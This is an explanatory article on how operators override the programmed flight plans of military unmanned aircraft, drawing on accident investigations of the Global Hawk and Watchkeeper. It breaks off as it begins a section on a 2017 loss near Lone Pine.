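# Human override of programmed flight plans in military unmanned aircraft

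## What it means to override a programmed flight

Many military unmanned aircraft fly a route programmed before take-off, which a remote operator can usually interrupt during flight. An override is a human command that replaces some or all of what the stored route or onboard software would have the aircraft do next. Overrides range from a small change in altitude to a deliberate crash.

An unmanned aircraft flies with no pilot on board. ICAO's *Frequently Used Terms*, a glossary from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, applies the name both to aircraft that someone fully controls from another place and to aircraft programmed to fly without intervention. Military practice combines the two. A person monitors and commands the aircraft from a control station on the ground or in another aircraft. The command link, a two-way radio or satellite connection, carries commands to the aircraft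 and its status back. An autopilot adjusts the control surfaces and engine to reach and hold a given heading, altitude and speed. The flight plan is the stored set of waypoints (points on the map that the aircraft is to pass), altitudes, speeds and conditional instructions that the aircraft follows without further commands. One common conditional instruction covers a lost link, which occurs when the aircraft has received no valid command signal for a set time.

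The autopilot keeps the aircraft flying, and the flight plan sets where it goes. Most overrides replace part of the plan and leave the autopilot working. Williams (2007), in *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains why by comparing what are in effect levels of control. To send the aircraft to a certain latitude and longitude, a pilot can put a waypoint there and leave the rest to software, or set a heading and watch until the aircraft arrives. The levels below heading are turn rate, bank angle, roll rate and finally roll acceleration, which the pilot of an ordinary light aircraft commands directly through the yoke. Lower levels give the pilot more immediate control but require more work.

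Williams inventoried 15 unmanned systems from nine manufacturers, and all 15 accepted waypoints. Only the Hunter and the Pioneer let a pilot move the control surfaces directly, and only during take-off or landing, when the pilot was within sight of the aircraft. So an override is nearly always an instruction to an autopilot, whatever the level of control.

### Three ways to command the aircraft

An undated briefing slide, *FATE Control Station Vehicle Control/Autopilot Simulation & Ground Testing Capabilities*, ranks three modes of control, which settles which instruction wins when two conflict. In Auto Flight, the aircraft follows a program loaded before launch, and nobody sends a command if the mission goes as planned. Directed Flight overrides Auto Flight with immediate commands, either broad ones such as hold, land and return to base, or autopilot settings such as heading, speed and altitude.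 Manual Flight, meaning control as if by stick and throttle from outside the aircraft, overrides both. The term "manual" is a little misleading, because a ground-based autopilot that lands the aircraft sends the same commands as a person holding a stick, and the slide counts both as Manual Flight.

Current aircraft don't fit those modes exactly. Pilots now fly continuously by hand mainly at take-off and landing. For years the MQ-9A Reaper, an armed surveillance aircraft of the Predator family, had one crew near the runway to launch and recover it and another, far away, to fly the mission. Williams found that even in hand-flying, the Predator joystick normally commands bank angle and rate of climb, while software moves the control surfaces.

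The Reaper needs less hand-flying than it used to. An automatic take-off and landing function lets the pilot activate and monitor a pre-planned profile. Rio Rosado's *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test* describes the function's first trial by operational test pilots, in February 2021. By 2023 student crews were landing Reapers this way over satellite, with a human crew still there to ensure safety of flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. Overriding an automatic landing means interrupting a program, whereas a pilot flying by hand has hardly anything to override, because changing heading only takes a different movement of the stick.

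The RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft about the size of a corporate jet, is the standard example of an aircraft that follows a stored plan a person can interrupt. According to NASA's *Global Hawk* summary, operators program a path instead of using a joystick, and the aircraft then flies itself for as long as 30 hours, staying in contact with the ground by satellite and line-of-sight radio. *Eyes Wide Open* (Grant, 2003) describes two control stations. One deploys with the aircraft for take-off and landing. The other, which may be on a different continent, supplies the flight plan and can change the aircraft's task at any time. Passing control from one station to another is called a handover.

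Crews learned gradually how far they could depart from the Global Hawk's programmed flight. During a deployment to Australia in 2001, they found that they could steer the aircraft to an unplanned point. That November, over Afghanistan, they turned one away from Kandahar towards a prison riot a few hundred miles to the north. One commander told Grant that a new heading took "a few keystrokes and mouse clicks". Aviation Week's *USAF no longer viewing Global Hawk as an autonomous system, official says* reported that such combat experience led the Air Force to drop its original idea of the Global Hawk as an autonomous platform and operate it as a remotely piloted aircraft.

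The newest combat aircraft take task-level commands, which state a goal, such as patrolling an area, and leave the route and manoeuvres to onboard software. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an F-22 fighter pilot gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that Anduril builds to fly alongside crewed fighters, and the jet's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. According to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, the Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres flown or details of the software, so the test provides little evidence beyond showing that a pilot can command a jet this way.

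This changes what an override replaces. The operator can read a stored plan in advance to see what the aircraft is about to do. When the aircraft has a task instead, the operator knows the goal but may have to watch the aircraft to find out how it will manoeuvre.

Sources can describe an aircraft correctly and still disagree about whether it is "autonomous", so the word is a poor guide to what an override involves. A working paper for ICAO (2017) quotes the agency's manual, which defines an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight. That definition excludes any aircraft with an override. Williams used the word for an aircraft that forms its own flight goals, and concluded that the Global Hawk had no autonomy, since it could only follow a route that a human had entered or deviate from it under human control. Grant called the same aircraft's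 flight control autonomous.

### Different acts under one name

"Override" has a similar problem, because people use it for acts with quite different consequences.

Redirecting sends the aircraft to a place, height or speed other than the planned one. The Global Hawk has a mode called Override Control, but Molinari's *Global Hawk Operational Overview*, a test pilot's briefing, describes it as controlling only heading, altitude, rate of climb or descent, and airspeed. Overriding a plan also includes pausing or aborting it. Pausing stops progress along the plan without abandoning it. The Global Hawk's Suspend command puts the aircraft into a holding orbit, and somebody still has to choose what it does next. Aborting gives up the mission and brings the aircraft back. On the Global Hawk, the return-to-base command starts another route loaded in advance, so the aircraft still follows a programmed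 route after the pilot aborts.

Some overrides suppress a single automatic action without changing the route. Cantwell (2021), in *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse*, gives an example from the RQ-4D, a Global Hawk derivative in the NATO force that he commanded. The aircraft lands itself, and if its systems indicate a poor approach, it breaks off and climbs away for another attempt, a manoeuvre called a go-around. In icing conditions, a climb could take the aircraft back into the ice, so the pilot switches off the automatic go-around. The pilot can still command a go-around manually if an approach looks unsafe.

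Flight termination is a command or automatic action that deliberately ends the flight, usually by crashing the aircraft in a chosen area. It counts as an override only when a person orders it. Unlike an abort, it can't be reversed, but it is sometimes the only command left. According to Molinari's briefing, the Global Hawk has no means of recovering from an unusual attitude (a steep bank or dive outside its normal range), so the pilot can only terminate the flight or wait to see whether the aircraft rights itself.

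Vetoing a weapon's release is different from overriding a flight plan, because it stops the weapon but may leave the aircraft on its programmed route. A rule that guarantees this veto therefore doesn't guarantee that an operator can change the route. Much of the policy debate uses "override" to mean control over the weapon. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09*, did not apply to unarmed unmanned platforms. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, which *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reproduces, included supervised weapons designed to let human operators "override operation of the weapon system". The department replaced that text in 2023, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a further update as pending.

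The same debate sorts human roles by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts:

- A human is in the loop when the system waits for a person to decide. The Washington Times (2024) gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome, in which software predicts a rocket's path and a person decides whether to launch an interceptor.
- A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself and a person can override it.
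- A human is out of the loop when the system acts with no human input.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes definitions of "on the loop" and "out of the loop" for robots that select targets and deliver force. These definitions apply well enough to flight if one specifies which loop is meant. *Principles into Practice* illustrates this with the AMRAAM air-to-air missile. A pilot decides to launch the missile, so a human is in that loop, but the missile then guides itself to the target with no human in the loop.

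The same distinction applies to the YFQ-44A. Janes reported a company statement that the aircraft's operator is "on the loop" but not in it, which refers to flying. When the aircraft fired an AMRAAM at a digital target in July 2026, the summary from Air Force Materiel Command's *Air Dominance Combined Test Force* stressed that humans kept oversight of the weapon's release. An article in War on the Rocks suggests abandoning the loop vocabulary for weapons, partly because it falsely implies continuous human oversight. That criticism seems to apply to flight too. "On the loop" means that a person could step in, but not that doing so would work.

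### From noticing to effect

For an override to prevent a harm, a sequence of things has to happen before the harm does:

1. The operator learns that there is a problem.
2. The operator understands what the problem is.
3. The operator decides what to do.
4. The operator sends a command, and the link carries it.
5. The aircraft accepts the command.
6. The aircraft can still avoid the harm.

The early steps are the easiest to take for granted. Cantwell writes that the RQ-4D keeps itself safely airborne with little help but lacks automated awareness of borders, threats, fuel and its own degrading systems. The operator has to supply that awareness, and may not have enough attention to spare. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition officer, said in a conference discussion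 in December 2026 that cognitive load was "literally overwhelming" operators. He was speaking generally, before he turned to uncrewed aircraft, and his remark is an official's worry, not a measurement.

An aircraft's behaviour is harder to understand when software chooses the manoeuvres, because a surprising turn may be a fault or a good solution that the operator had not thought of. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot describes overriding an uncrewed combat aircraft that had turned inappropriately. He commanded a heading that the team had chosen beforehand, and he had an expert on call. The team had done much of the understanding and deciding before the flight, and an operator in combat will seldom have that help.

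Near a border, whether the later steps work depends on distance. Cantwell gives the RQ-4D's speed as 350 knots, its bank angle as under 20 degrees and its turn radius as often more than 5 miles. An aircraft heading straight at a border keeps getting closer until it has turned through 90 degrees, by which point it has moved one turn radius, say 5 miles, towards the line. At 350 knots it covers about a nautical mile every ten seconds, so half a minute spent noticing the problem, deciding and waiting for a backup link adds about 3 miles. (The half-minute is an assumption, but Cantwell warns that switching to a backup link can use up precious time.) The turn therefore needs roughly 8 miles. The override works if the problem arises 15 miles out, but at 6 miles the aircraft will cross the border even if it receives the same command over the same link and obeys it perfectly.

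The override at 6 miles is nominal, meaning that it exists in the design whether or not it would work in time. An effective override changes the aircraft's behaviour in the intended way before the harm occurs. A list of the aircraft's commands can show only that a nominal override exists. Whether an override is effective depends on the particular harm and on when the sequence starts, so the same command can be effective at one moment of a flight and only nominal a minute later.

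An override works only if all six steps succeed. If each step succeeded 95% of the time (an invented figure) and failures were independent, the whole sequence would succeed about 74% of the time, since 0.95<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.74. Real failures probably cluster, because an overloaded operator is likely both to notice late and to misread what he sees. If so, 74% is too low. Starting early helps most. The RQ-4D pilot who switches off the automatic go-around before the aircraft has any reason to begin one has completed all six steps before any harm is imminent.

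## How a flight plan is written, checked and flown

The planners of a Global Hawk flight have to make most of the decisions in advance that the crew of a piloted aircraft could make as the need arises. This is because the flight plan runs from the first taxi to the last and includes what the aircraft should do if something fails.

In the early years this took months. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, quotes a timetable from an accident board's report of February 2000. Broadly, the work goes like this:

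1. The organisations involved agree on the mission, the targets and the route. On the Global Hawk this began up to 270 days before the flight, and the mission planners became active 90 days before it.
2. Planners enter the waypoints, with an altitude and a speed for each part of the route.
3. They attach contingency routes, which are stored alternative routes that the aircraft takes when a set condition occurs, such as a lost link or an engine fault. They also enter the airfields to which the aircraft can divert.
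4. They validate the plan, meaning that they check it for errors and correct what they find. Once the targets were final, writing and validating a Global Hawk plan took three to five weeks.
5. The ground crew load the plan into the aircraft.
6. The onboard computers fly it.

Validation was scheduled to take ten days, starting 18 days before the flight. If everything went to schedule, the planners finished about eight days before take-off, and the plan could not account for later events.

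### A small plan and its branches

The table shows an invented plan for a patrol over the sea. Airfield B is near the route, about 220 nautical miles from home. With its engine off, the aircraft can glide 2.5 nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of altitude.

| Waypoint | Distance from home (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Speed to next point (knots) | After a lost link, fly to | After an engine failure, fly to |
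|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20,000 | 250 | Home | Home |
| 2 | 100 | 50,000 | 340 | Home | Home |
| 3 | 250 | 55,000 | 340 | Home | Airfield B |
| 4 (patrol begins) | 500 | 60,000 | 340 | Waypoint 3, then home | Airfield B |
| 5 (patrol ends) | 600 | 60,000 | 340 | Waypoint 3, then home | Airfield B |
| 6 (final approach) | 5 | 3,000 | 150 | Home | Home |

Each entry in the last two columns stands for another route, which has its own waypoints, altitudes and speeds and ends with a landing and a taxi. The right branch depends on where the aircraft is. At waypoint 3, an aircraft that has lost its link still has a working engine and can fly the 250 miles home. If its engine fails there, it can glide only about 137 miles, so it has to go to Airfield B.

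At waypoint 4, the plan includes no airfield within gliding range. The aircraft can glide 150 miles, and Airfield B is now about 280 miles behind it. Suppose that Airfield C is only 90 miles away, but the planners left it out. The pilot can command a heading towards C and the aircraft will get there, but it will have no stored route for landing. The planners therefore partly determined, weeks earlier, what the pilot can usefully command.

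Global Hawk planners can give the pilot such a choice. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of a 2018 crash, a plan contains both "stitched" and "unstitched" waypoints. The aircraft's software follows the stitched ones automatically but uses an unstitched one, typically a divert airfield, only if a pilot selects it. If the planners had entered Airfield C as an unstitched waypoint, the aircraft would never go there by itself, but the pilot could send it there to land.

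### Checking the plan and flying it

Real plans are much larger than six waypoints. *Innovative Development* (Drezner and Leonard, 2002), a RAND history of the Global Hawk test programme, describes missions with hundreds. The Global Hawk's planning software had to work with the Air Force's general mission planning system, whose designers had not allowed for flights that long. The contractors knew when they bid that a planning system fit for sustained operations would need significantly more money. The programme chose not to spend it because its purpose was to show that the aircraft had military value, and nobody had defined that value to include preparing flights quickly.

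The more waypoints a plan has, the more likely it is to contain an error that the checkers miss. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plan has 400 waypoints, counting all the branches, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing such an error. If the errors are independent, the chance that the plan contains at least one is about 33%, since 1 − 0.999<sup>400</sup> ≈ 0.33. An error on the main route will probably show up the first time the aircraft flies it, but one on a contingency route can stay hidden until the aircraft is already in trouble and has to use that route.

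*Flying Blind*, a *Discover* magazine report from the period of the Global Hawk's first flights over Afghanistan, describes how a crew loaded and flew a plan. A computer on a trolley connected to the aircraft through a small port under the engine. The aircraft checked its systems, the ground crew transferred the plan, and an operator clicked a take-off button. Two onboard computers then tracked the aircraft's location, altitude, attitude and control surfaces, and calculated how to steer and take pictures to carry out the plan. If something failed, the computers selected a stored emergency plan based on how serious the fault was and how far the mission had progressed. The aircraft might hold and wait for the ground controllers, return to base, or make an emergency landing.

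Automatic choices like these depend on the aircraft's measurements, and a sound instruction can do harm if a measurement is wrong. In November 2000 a Fire Scout, the US Navy's unmanned helicopter, was hovering at 500 feet with antennas damaged during ground handling. According to Williams, its radar altimeter gave a height of 2 feet. After the command to land, the helicopter descended 2 feet, and its control system registered a landing and shut down the engine at 498 feet. Shutting down the engine after landing is sensible, so reading through the program beforehand would probably not have prevented the crash.

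### The taxi accident of December 1999

In the Global Hawk's best-known planning accident, the instruction itself was wrong. On 6 December 1999, the third Global Hawk built, air vehicle 3, developed a temperature problem in the bay that holds its avionics. Its early return to Edwards Air Force Base in California put it onto its contingency routes. Drezner and Leonard write that air traffic there then forced it onto a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing. It landed safely and came to a full stop. When it began to taxi, the plan had it accelerate and turn right, as it would after take-off. It ran into the desert and stopped with its nose in the sand.

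Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reports an Air Force statement that the Global Hawk had received a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots, or about 178 miles per hour. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) gives the same figure and traces it to the planning software. The software used 155 knots as the aircraft's descent speed and entered it between any two consecutive waypoints whose altitudes differed by more than a certain amount. The developers had not expected two taxi waypoints to differ by that much, but these two did, so the software applied the descent speed to an aircraft on the ground.

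The sources disagree about whether this was a software fault. Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, reported that the accident board blamed a software glitch, and Williams wrote of a "software bug" in 2004. Two years later he wrote that the software had performed as designed. Both descriptions seem fair, since the program followed its rule correctly and the rule was wrong for taxiing. The software would therefore have passed a test of whether it followed its rules. To find the error, someone had to look at the finished plan, or simulate that branch, and notice that the aircraft would taxi at 155 knots.

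The planners had never validated the taxi commands for that contingency. Drezner and Leonard call the accident a direct result of cumbersome planning combined with an accelerated test programme. Staff were working on five or more mission plans at a time. The 31st Test and Evaluation Squadron, an Air Force unit that supplied up to half of the planning capacity, said afterwards that it had anticipated a breakdown in mission planning. That claim may reflect hindsight, but the workload is well documented, and the accident report listed it as a contributing factor.

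The crew's best chance to prevent the accident came before the aircraft began taxiing. It needed their command to start, so they could have withheld the command and presumably had the aircraft towed. They had no reason to, because they didn't know the intended speed was 155 knots. Williams concluded that a crew who command an aircraft to taxi should have information about its intended speed. He also cited an analysis in which Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force major, found the Global Hawk's status reports difficult to interpret, partly because they came in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that programmers use.

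Once the aircraft was moving, a command to stop would have had to reach it within a few seconds of the first sign of trouble. Discover gives the engine's thrust as 7,150 pounds, and Williams gives the aircraft's weight as 26,750 pounds. At full thrust, ignoring friction and drag, an aircraft of that weight would gain about 5 knots every second. After ten seconds it would be moving at roughly 50 knots and would have rolled about 130 metres. The aircraft had burned fuel and was lighter than this, so it could have accelerated faster, but it may not have used full thrust. The crew had an effective override until they ordered the taxi, but soon afterwards it was probably only nominal.

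The Air Force changed its validation procedures and stopped all Global Hawk test flights until March 2000. It also moved responsibility for the tests from the contractor to its own flight test centre. Some participants told Drezner and Leonard that the centre might have avoided the accident by working more slowly and with more structure, but others disagreed about whether the contractor's role had contributed to it.

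### The loss off Rota

A plan can also fail by leaving something out. On 26 June 2018, an RQ-4B, a later and larger Global Hawk, was flying from North Dakota to the Middle East. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that after 11 hours and 49 minutes it began to send fault codes for low oil quantity and pressure because a cracked line was leaking oil. The engine shut down 26 minutes later. The pilot turned toward Naval Station Rota in Spain and glided for almost an hour before concluding that the aircraft could not reach the base and ditching it in the sea. The loss was $98.83 million.

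Three airfields in Portugal were closer than Rota. The accident board found that the pilot could have used any of them if the planners had put its waypoints in the plan, stitched or unstitched, but they had coded only Rota. Without stored waypoints, the pilot would have had to land manually, which the board noted Global Hawk pilots do not learn to do. The pilot therefore had to choose between crashing into the ocean and trying to reach Rota.

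The invented plan has the same gap at waypoint 4, and here it led to the loss of an aircraft. The oil line caused the engine failure, but the plan left the pilot with no runway to divert to. The pilot had warning of the fault, decided to divert, and had enough control to glide the aircraft for an hour and ditch it off the coast. Better training in how to override the planned route would not have given the pilot somewhere to land. Administrative problems had kept the three airfields off the planners' list before anyone planned this flight, and that was the decisive omission.

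The board also wrote of "overconfidence" in a community whose aircraft had performed almost flawlessly over 295,000 flight hours. That record helps to explain the omission. When engines rarely fail, a missing divert airfield almost never affects a flight, so planners' experience gives them no reason to add it.

The obvious remedy for the Rota accident, storing more airfields and more routes to them, could make an accident like the one at Edwards more likely. Planners would have to check every addition, and at Edwards they had already stored a route that they had not checked. Unstitched waypoints reduce this risk a little, because the aircraft flies to them only if a pilot selects them. But a pilot who selects one is probably already dealing with an emergency, and has no time to look for mistakes in it.

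### From a fixed plan to rerouting in flight

A plan written weeks ahead suits a stationary target. Drezner and Leonard describe an aircraft designed to be fully autonomous, and one operator told them that people had expected to use it like a "wind-up toy". The 31st Test and Evaluation Squadron wanted more from it, and during the test exercises its operators learned to "trick" the aircraft into photographing targets that were not in the plan. This redirected the sensor, a smaller change than redirecting the aircraft, but the people who used the images came to care more about such retasking than about how many pictures the aircraft took per flight.

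Combat pushed the Air Force further in the same direction. It gave up the idea of the Global Hawk as an autonomous platform because, Aviation Week reported, a remotely piloted aircraft could respond rapidly to changes on the battlefield. No planner could have entered beforehand a change like the diversion from Kandahar to a prison riot in November 2001. But one Air Force officer told Discover that the Global Hawk "works best when you just sit back and let it fly itself".

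In 2018 planners were still coding waypoints weeks before each flight, and the aircraft still followed them without direct control from a pilot, but crews had become more willing to leave the plan. They had several ways to do so. They could click to change the heading or altitude, which is quick but means that someone has to keep deciding where the aircraft goes next. They could select an unstitched waypoint if the planners had entered a suitable one. According to Discover, they could also send the aircraft a whole new mission plan in flight.

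A new plan can replace every waypoint and branch at once, but someone has to write it, and an unchecked plan may contain the same kind of error as the one at Edwards. Off Rota, the crew had about an hour and a half between the first fault codes and the ditching. The board evidently did not think they could have written a landing route for a Portuguese airfield in that time, because it described the pilot's only options as Rota or the ocean. Sending up a new plan is therefore most useful when somebody has prepared it in advance or the crew have hours to spare.

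Returning on a stored route can also require action by the pilot. On 6 August 2021, an RQ-4B was flying near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota when a workstation in its control station locked up, and the aircraft had to return on a preprogrammed route already stored on board. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED*, the aircraft did not descend as planned because the pilot had not disconnected the control station from it before it reached the start of its approach. It crashed into a field.

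## What an override command can and cannot change

A pilot can leave the flight plan only through commands that the aircraft accepts. Some of these commands also remove a protection that the plan or the software provided.

### The Global Hawk's six commands

Molinari's briefing lists six commands for departing from a Global Hawk's programmed mission. The briefing is undated and doesn't specify a variant, but it seems to describe an early one, because its slides still show a "possible" design for the pilot's main display. Later aircraft may have different limits.

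| Command | What the pilot sets | What stays automatic | How the aircraft rejoins a stored route | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-Track Control | Altitude, and airspeed down to 10 knots below the schedule | Steering along the planned track, and the rate of climb or descent | It never leaves the track | None listed |
| Override Control | Heading, altitude, rate of climb or descent up to 1,600 feet per minute, and airspeed down to 10 knots below the schedule | Control surfaces and engine | The pilot sends Go To | None listed |
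| Suspend | When to start holding | An oval holding orbit | The pilot sends Go To | Guaranteed terrain avoidance |
| Go To | A waypoint | The flight to that waypoint | The plan resumes at the waypoint | Guaranteed terrain avoidance until the aircraft passes the waypoint |
| Return to base | When to go home | A stored contingency route | The command itself starts that route | None listed |
| Land | When to land | The approach and landing | It joins the landing part of the plan | Guaranteed terrain avoidance, and sometimes the automatic go-around |

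The briefing doesn't list any protection that is lost under On-Track Control or Override Control. But a pilot who commands a lower altitude or a new heading presumably also loses the clearance from high ground that the planners built into the route.

The limits on climbing matter most near the ground. At 200 knots, an aircraft climbing at 1,600 feet per minute takes just over three minutes to gain 5,000 feet and covers about 10 nautical miles in that time. If the high ground is nearer than that, the pilot has to turn. Slowing down delays arrival only slightly. A 100-nautical-mile flight takes 30 minutes at 200 knots and about 31 and a half at 190, so a pilot who needs to arrive ten minutes late must use another command. The airspeed limit probably keeps the aircraft away from a stall, when the wings no longer produce enough lift.

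Suspend can use up those ten minutes, but the aircraft needs room to orbit. The straight legs of the orbit last one minute below 14,000 feet and a minute and a half above. With the speed and turn radius that Cantwell gives for the later RQ-4D, 350 knots and 5 miles, the higher orbit would be about 19 nautical miles long and 10 wide. The main danger at that height is crossing a nearby border, while lower down it is hitting terrain, since the planners may have checked only the route itself for high ground.

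The pilot uses Go To to return the aircraft to its plan from On-Track Control, Override Control or Suspend. The path to a waypoint may be unsafe even when the waypoint itself is safe. Suppose a planned route goes around a mountain through waypoints 7, 8 and 9. If the pilot sends the aircraft directly from waypoint 7 to waypoint 9, the straight line between them may cross the mountain.

The return-to-base command avoids that problem by using a route that the planners wrote in full. The pilot then relies on the planners to have checked the route, and must complete any step it requires. The pilot near Grand Forks in 2021 had not completed a required step.

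The effect of the Land command depends on where the aircraft is when the pilot sends it. If the aircraft has not yet reached the initial approach fix, the waypoint where the approach begins, it flies directly there and follows the plan down to the runway. If the pilot sends the command after the aircraft passes that waypoint, even by a few seconds, the aircraft receives a "must land" command, which blocks the automatic go-around.

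Molinari states that the Global Hawk cannot recover from an unusual attitude. In practice, this means a pilot can't use the six commands to level an aircraft that has rolled over, because none of them sets bank or pitch directly.

### Which instruction wins

Every aircraft that accepts overrides needs an order of precedence for conflicting instructions. Protective software that ranks above the pilot can limit a command, as the Global Hawk's does by capping the rate of climb, or reject it.

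The Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan, has protections of both kinds. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), an official crash investigation, describes them. A computer in the control station checks flight commands for terrain clearance, compliance with airspace limits, and whether the aircraft could still glide to an emergency landing site. The onboard computer accepts only valid commands and, in normal flight, keeps the aircraft within its design limits. Watchkeeper crews therefore get a terrain check, while several Global Hawk commands do not guarantee terrain clearance. But these protections may also prevent a crew from breaking a rule when it has a good reason to.

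During a landing, the crew can switch protections off. From the highest rank to the lowest, the order is:

1. A manual abort stops the landing, whatever else the crew have selected.
2. Master Override makes the aircraft continue despite any automatic abort.
3. Any of 20 conditions, such as drifting too far sideways or bouncing too hard, triggers an automatic abort. Before the approach, the crew can switch off 12 of these, using 11 separate overrides.
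4. If nothing triggers an abort, the aircraft lands.

After an abort in the air, the aircraft climbs away and can try again. Thales UK, the prime contractor, recommended Master Override for cases where going around might put people at greater risk.

Whether a crew should switch off a protection depends on what will happen if they leave it on. As an invented example, suppose that half of all aborts are false alarms and that landing despite a real one destroys the aircraft. If an abort has just occurred and the crew have fuel for only one more approach, they should override, because an even chance of landing is better than running out of fuel. If they have fuel for several more hours, they should go around, because another attempt takes only a few minutes. The RQ-4D pilots who switch off the automatic go-around in icing conditions make the same comparison.

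### The Watchkeeper crash at Boscombe Down

On 2 November 2015, Watchkeeper WK006 returned to Boscombe Down, an airfield in southern England, with cloud below 100 feet and visibility of 200 metres. The ground equipment that normally helps guide landings was not working, so the aircraft relied on GPS. It also had two laser altimeters, which measure height by bouncing light off the ground.

The manufacturer gave the altimeters' effective range as 1 to 50 metres, but the landing software began using their readings at the connect point, the waypoint where the landing phase starts. The aircraft reached that point at about 110 metres. Cloud just below the aircraft reflected the laser light, and both altimeters read less than a metre.

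A reading that low opened a period of a few seconds in which the software looked for signs of a touchdown. If the aircraft had not touched down and begun to roll along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the low reading, the software aborted the landing. The software detected a touchdown from the aircraft's motion, using two quantities:

- *a* is the amount by which the upward acceleration exceeds normal gravity, in metres per second squared.
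- *q* is the rate at which the nose rises, in degrees per second, so it is negative when the nose drops.

If *a* − *q* exceeded 7 for a tenth of a second, the software registered a touchdown. In a real landing, the main wheels hit the runway, which makes *a* positive, and then the nose drops, which makes *q* negative. But WK006 was above its glide path at the connect point, so it lowered its nose at up to 12 degrees per second to reach the path. At that rate, *q* is −12, so *a* − *q* exceeds 7 whenever *a* is above −5. The software could therefore register a touchdown while the aircraft was starting to descend.

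Before the first approach, the crew had switched off the abort for flying too close to the ground. Their reference cards for landing in cloud called for this, to prevent false alarms caused by the cloud. Because a known fault had swapped two labels, they did it by selecting the override labelled "Altitude Deviation". According to the Defence Safety Authority, the abort would otherwise have stopped all three approaches.

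On the first approach, the time limit expired and the software aborted the landing. The crew sent the land command again to make the aircraft rejoin the approach, but the aircraft turned right, towards the first waypoint of the landing route, and they had to abort manually to bring it back. On the second approach, the software registered a touchdown and a bounce while the aircraft was still more than 300 feet up, and then the time limit triggered another abort.

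The crew discussed the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight, and about three minutes after the second abort they selected Master Override. The third approach went as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 362 | The aircraft reaches the connect point, and the laser altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 metres. |
| 61 | – | The software registers a touchdown and a bounce. |
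| 59 | – | The time limit expires, but Master Override prevents an abort. |
| 58 | 325 | The software records that the aircraft is on the ground and keeps that record. |
| 22 | 136 | The software rejects both altimeters as unreliable, and Master Override prevents another abort. |
| 1.7 | 23 | The aircraft reaches the height for its final levelling-off, and the software moves at once to its post-landing actions. |
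| 1.5 | – | The tail surfaces push the nose down to press the nose wheel onto the runway. |
| 0 | 0 | The aircraft hits the runway about 35 degrees nose down. |

The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reported that the £1 million aircraft was a write-off.

Master Override suppressed the aborts but did not correct the false readings that caused them. The software eventually rejected the faulty altimeters, but by then it had recorded the aircraft as on the ground for 36 seconds, and rejecting them did not change that. The first two aborts must have looked like faults in a healthy aircraft. Bad data had triggered both, but the second stopped an approach on which the software had already registered a false touchdown.

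The crew still had an effective override for most of the third approach. A manual abort ranked above Master Override, and according to the Defence Safety Authority, any abort resets the record to show that the aircraft is in the air. Pressing the abort key should therefore have saved the aircraft for almost 57 seconds after the false record became fixed. But the crew had little reason to press it. Their displays showed the bounce briefly, but the caution that stayed on through three approaches was "land status timeout", from which they could not tell that the software had recorded a landing in mid-air.

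The crew also had no need to force a landing. WK006 had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five. The captain told investigators that he felt under pressure to land within the crew's duty period, although he knew that plenty of it remained. He said he had also considered the approach of darkness, because the crew were not used to recovering the aircraft in the dark. These concerns were understandable, but none of them made another attempt more dangerous than removing the protections. The panel judged the selection of Master Override premature and classed it as a contributory factor. It classed only the cloud, the use of laser readings at the connect point and the flawed software logic as causal.

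### The earlier Watchkeeper crash

The Army lost WK006 to much the same fault that had destroyed another Watchkeeper, WK031, at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. WK031 also recorded a false touchdown and carried out its post-landing actions in the air. A gust of wind caused the false detection on WK031, whereas the aircraft's descent to its glide path caused it on WK006.

As well as suppressing aborts, Master Override can change the height at which the software starts looking for a touchdown. When the override is selected and the laser altimeters have been rejected, that height rises from 1 metre to 20 metres, to allow for errors in the GPS height. The allowance is reasonable, because an aircraft that doesn't know its exact height might otherwise fail to detect its landing. But it also means that a gust can cause a false detection over far more of the approach. On WK031, the false detection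 occurred within this extended range.

The military regulator issued safety advice in February 2015, and the Army resumed flying from Boscombe Down in March, but the software could still record a landing in mid-air. The government published its *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) in August 2016, nine months after the second crash, that of WK006. Avoiding the gust that destroyed WK031 would not have saved WK006, because a different motion could satisfy the same faulty landing test.

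### The loss near Lone Pine

A crew can also remove a protection by following the correct procedure. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on an RQ-4B lost near Lone Pine, California, on 21 June 2017 describes an example.

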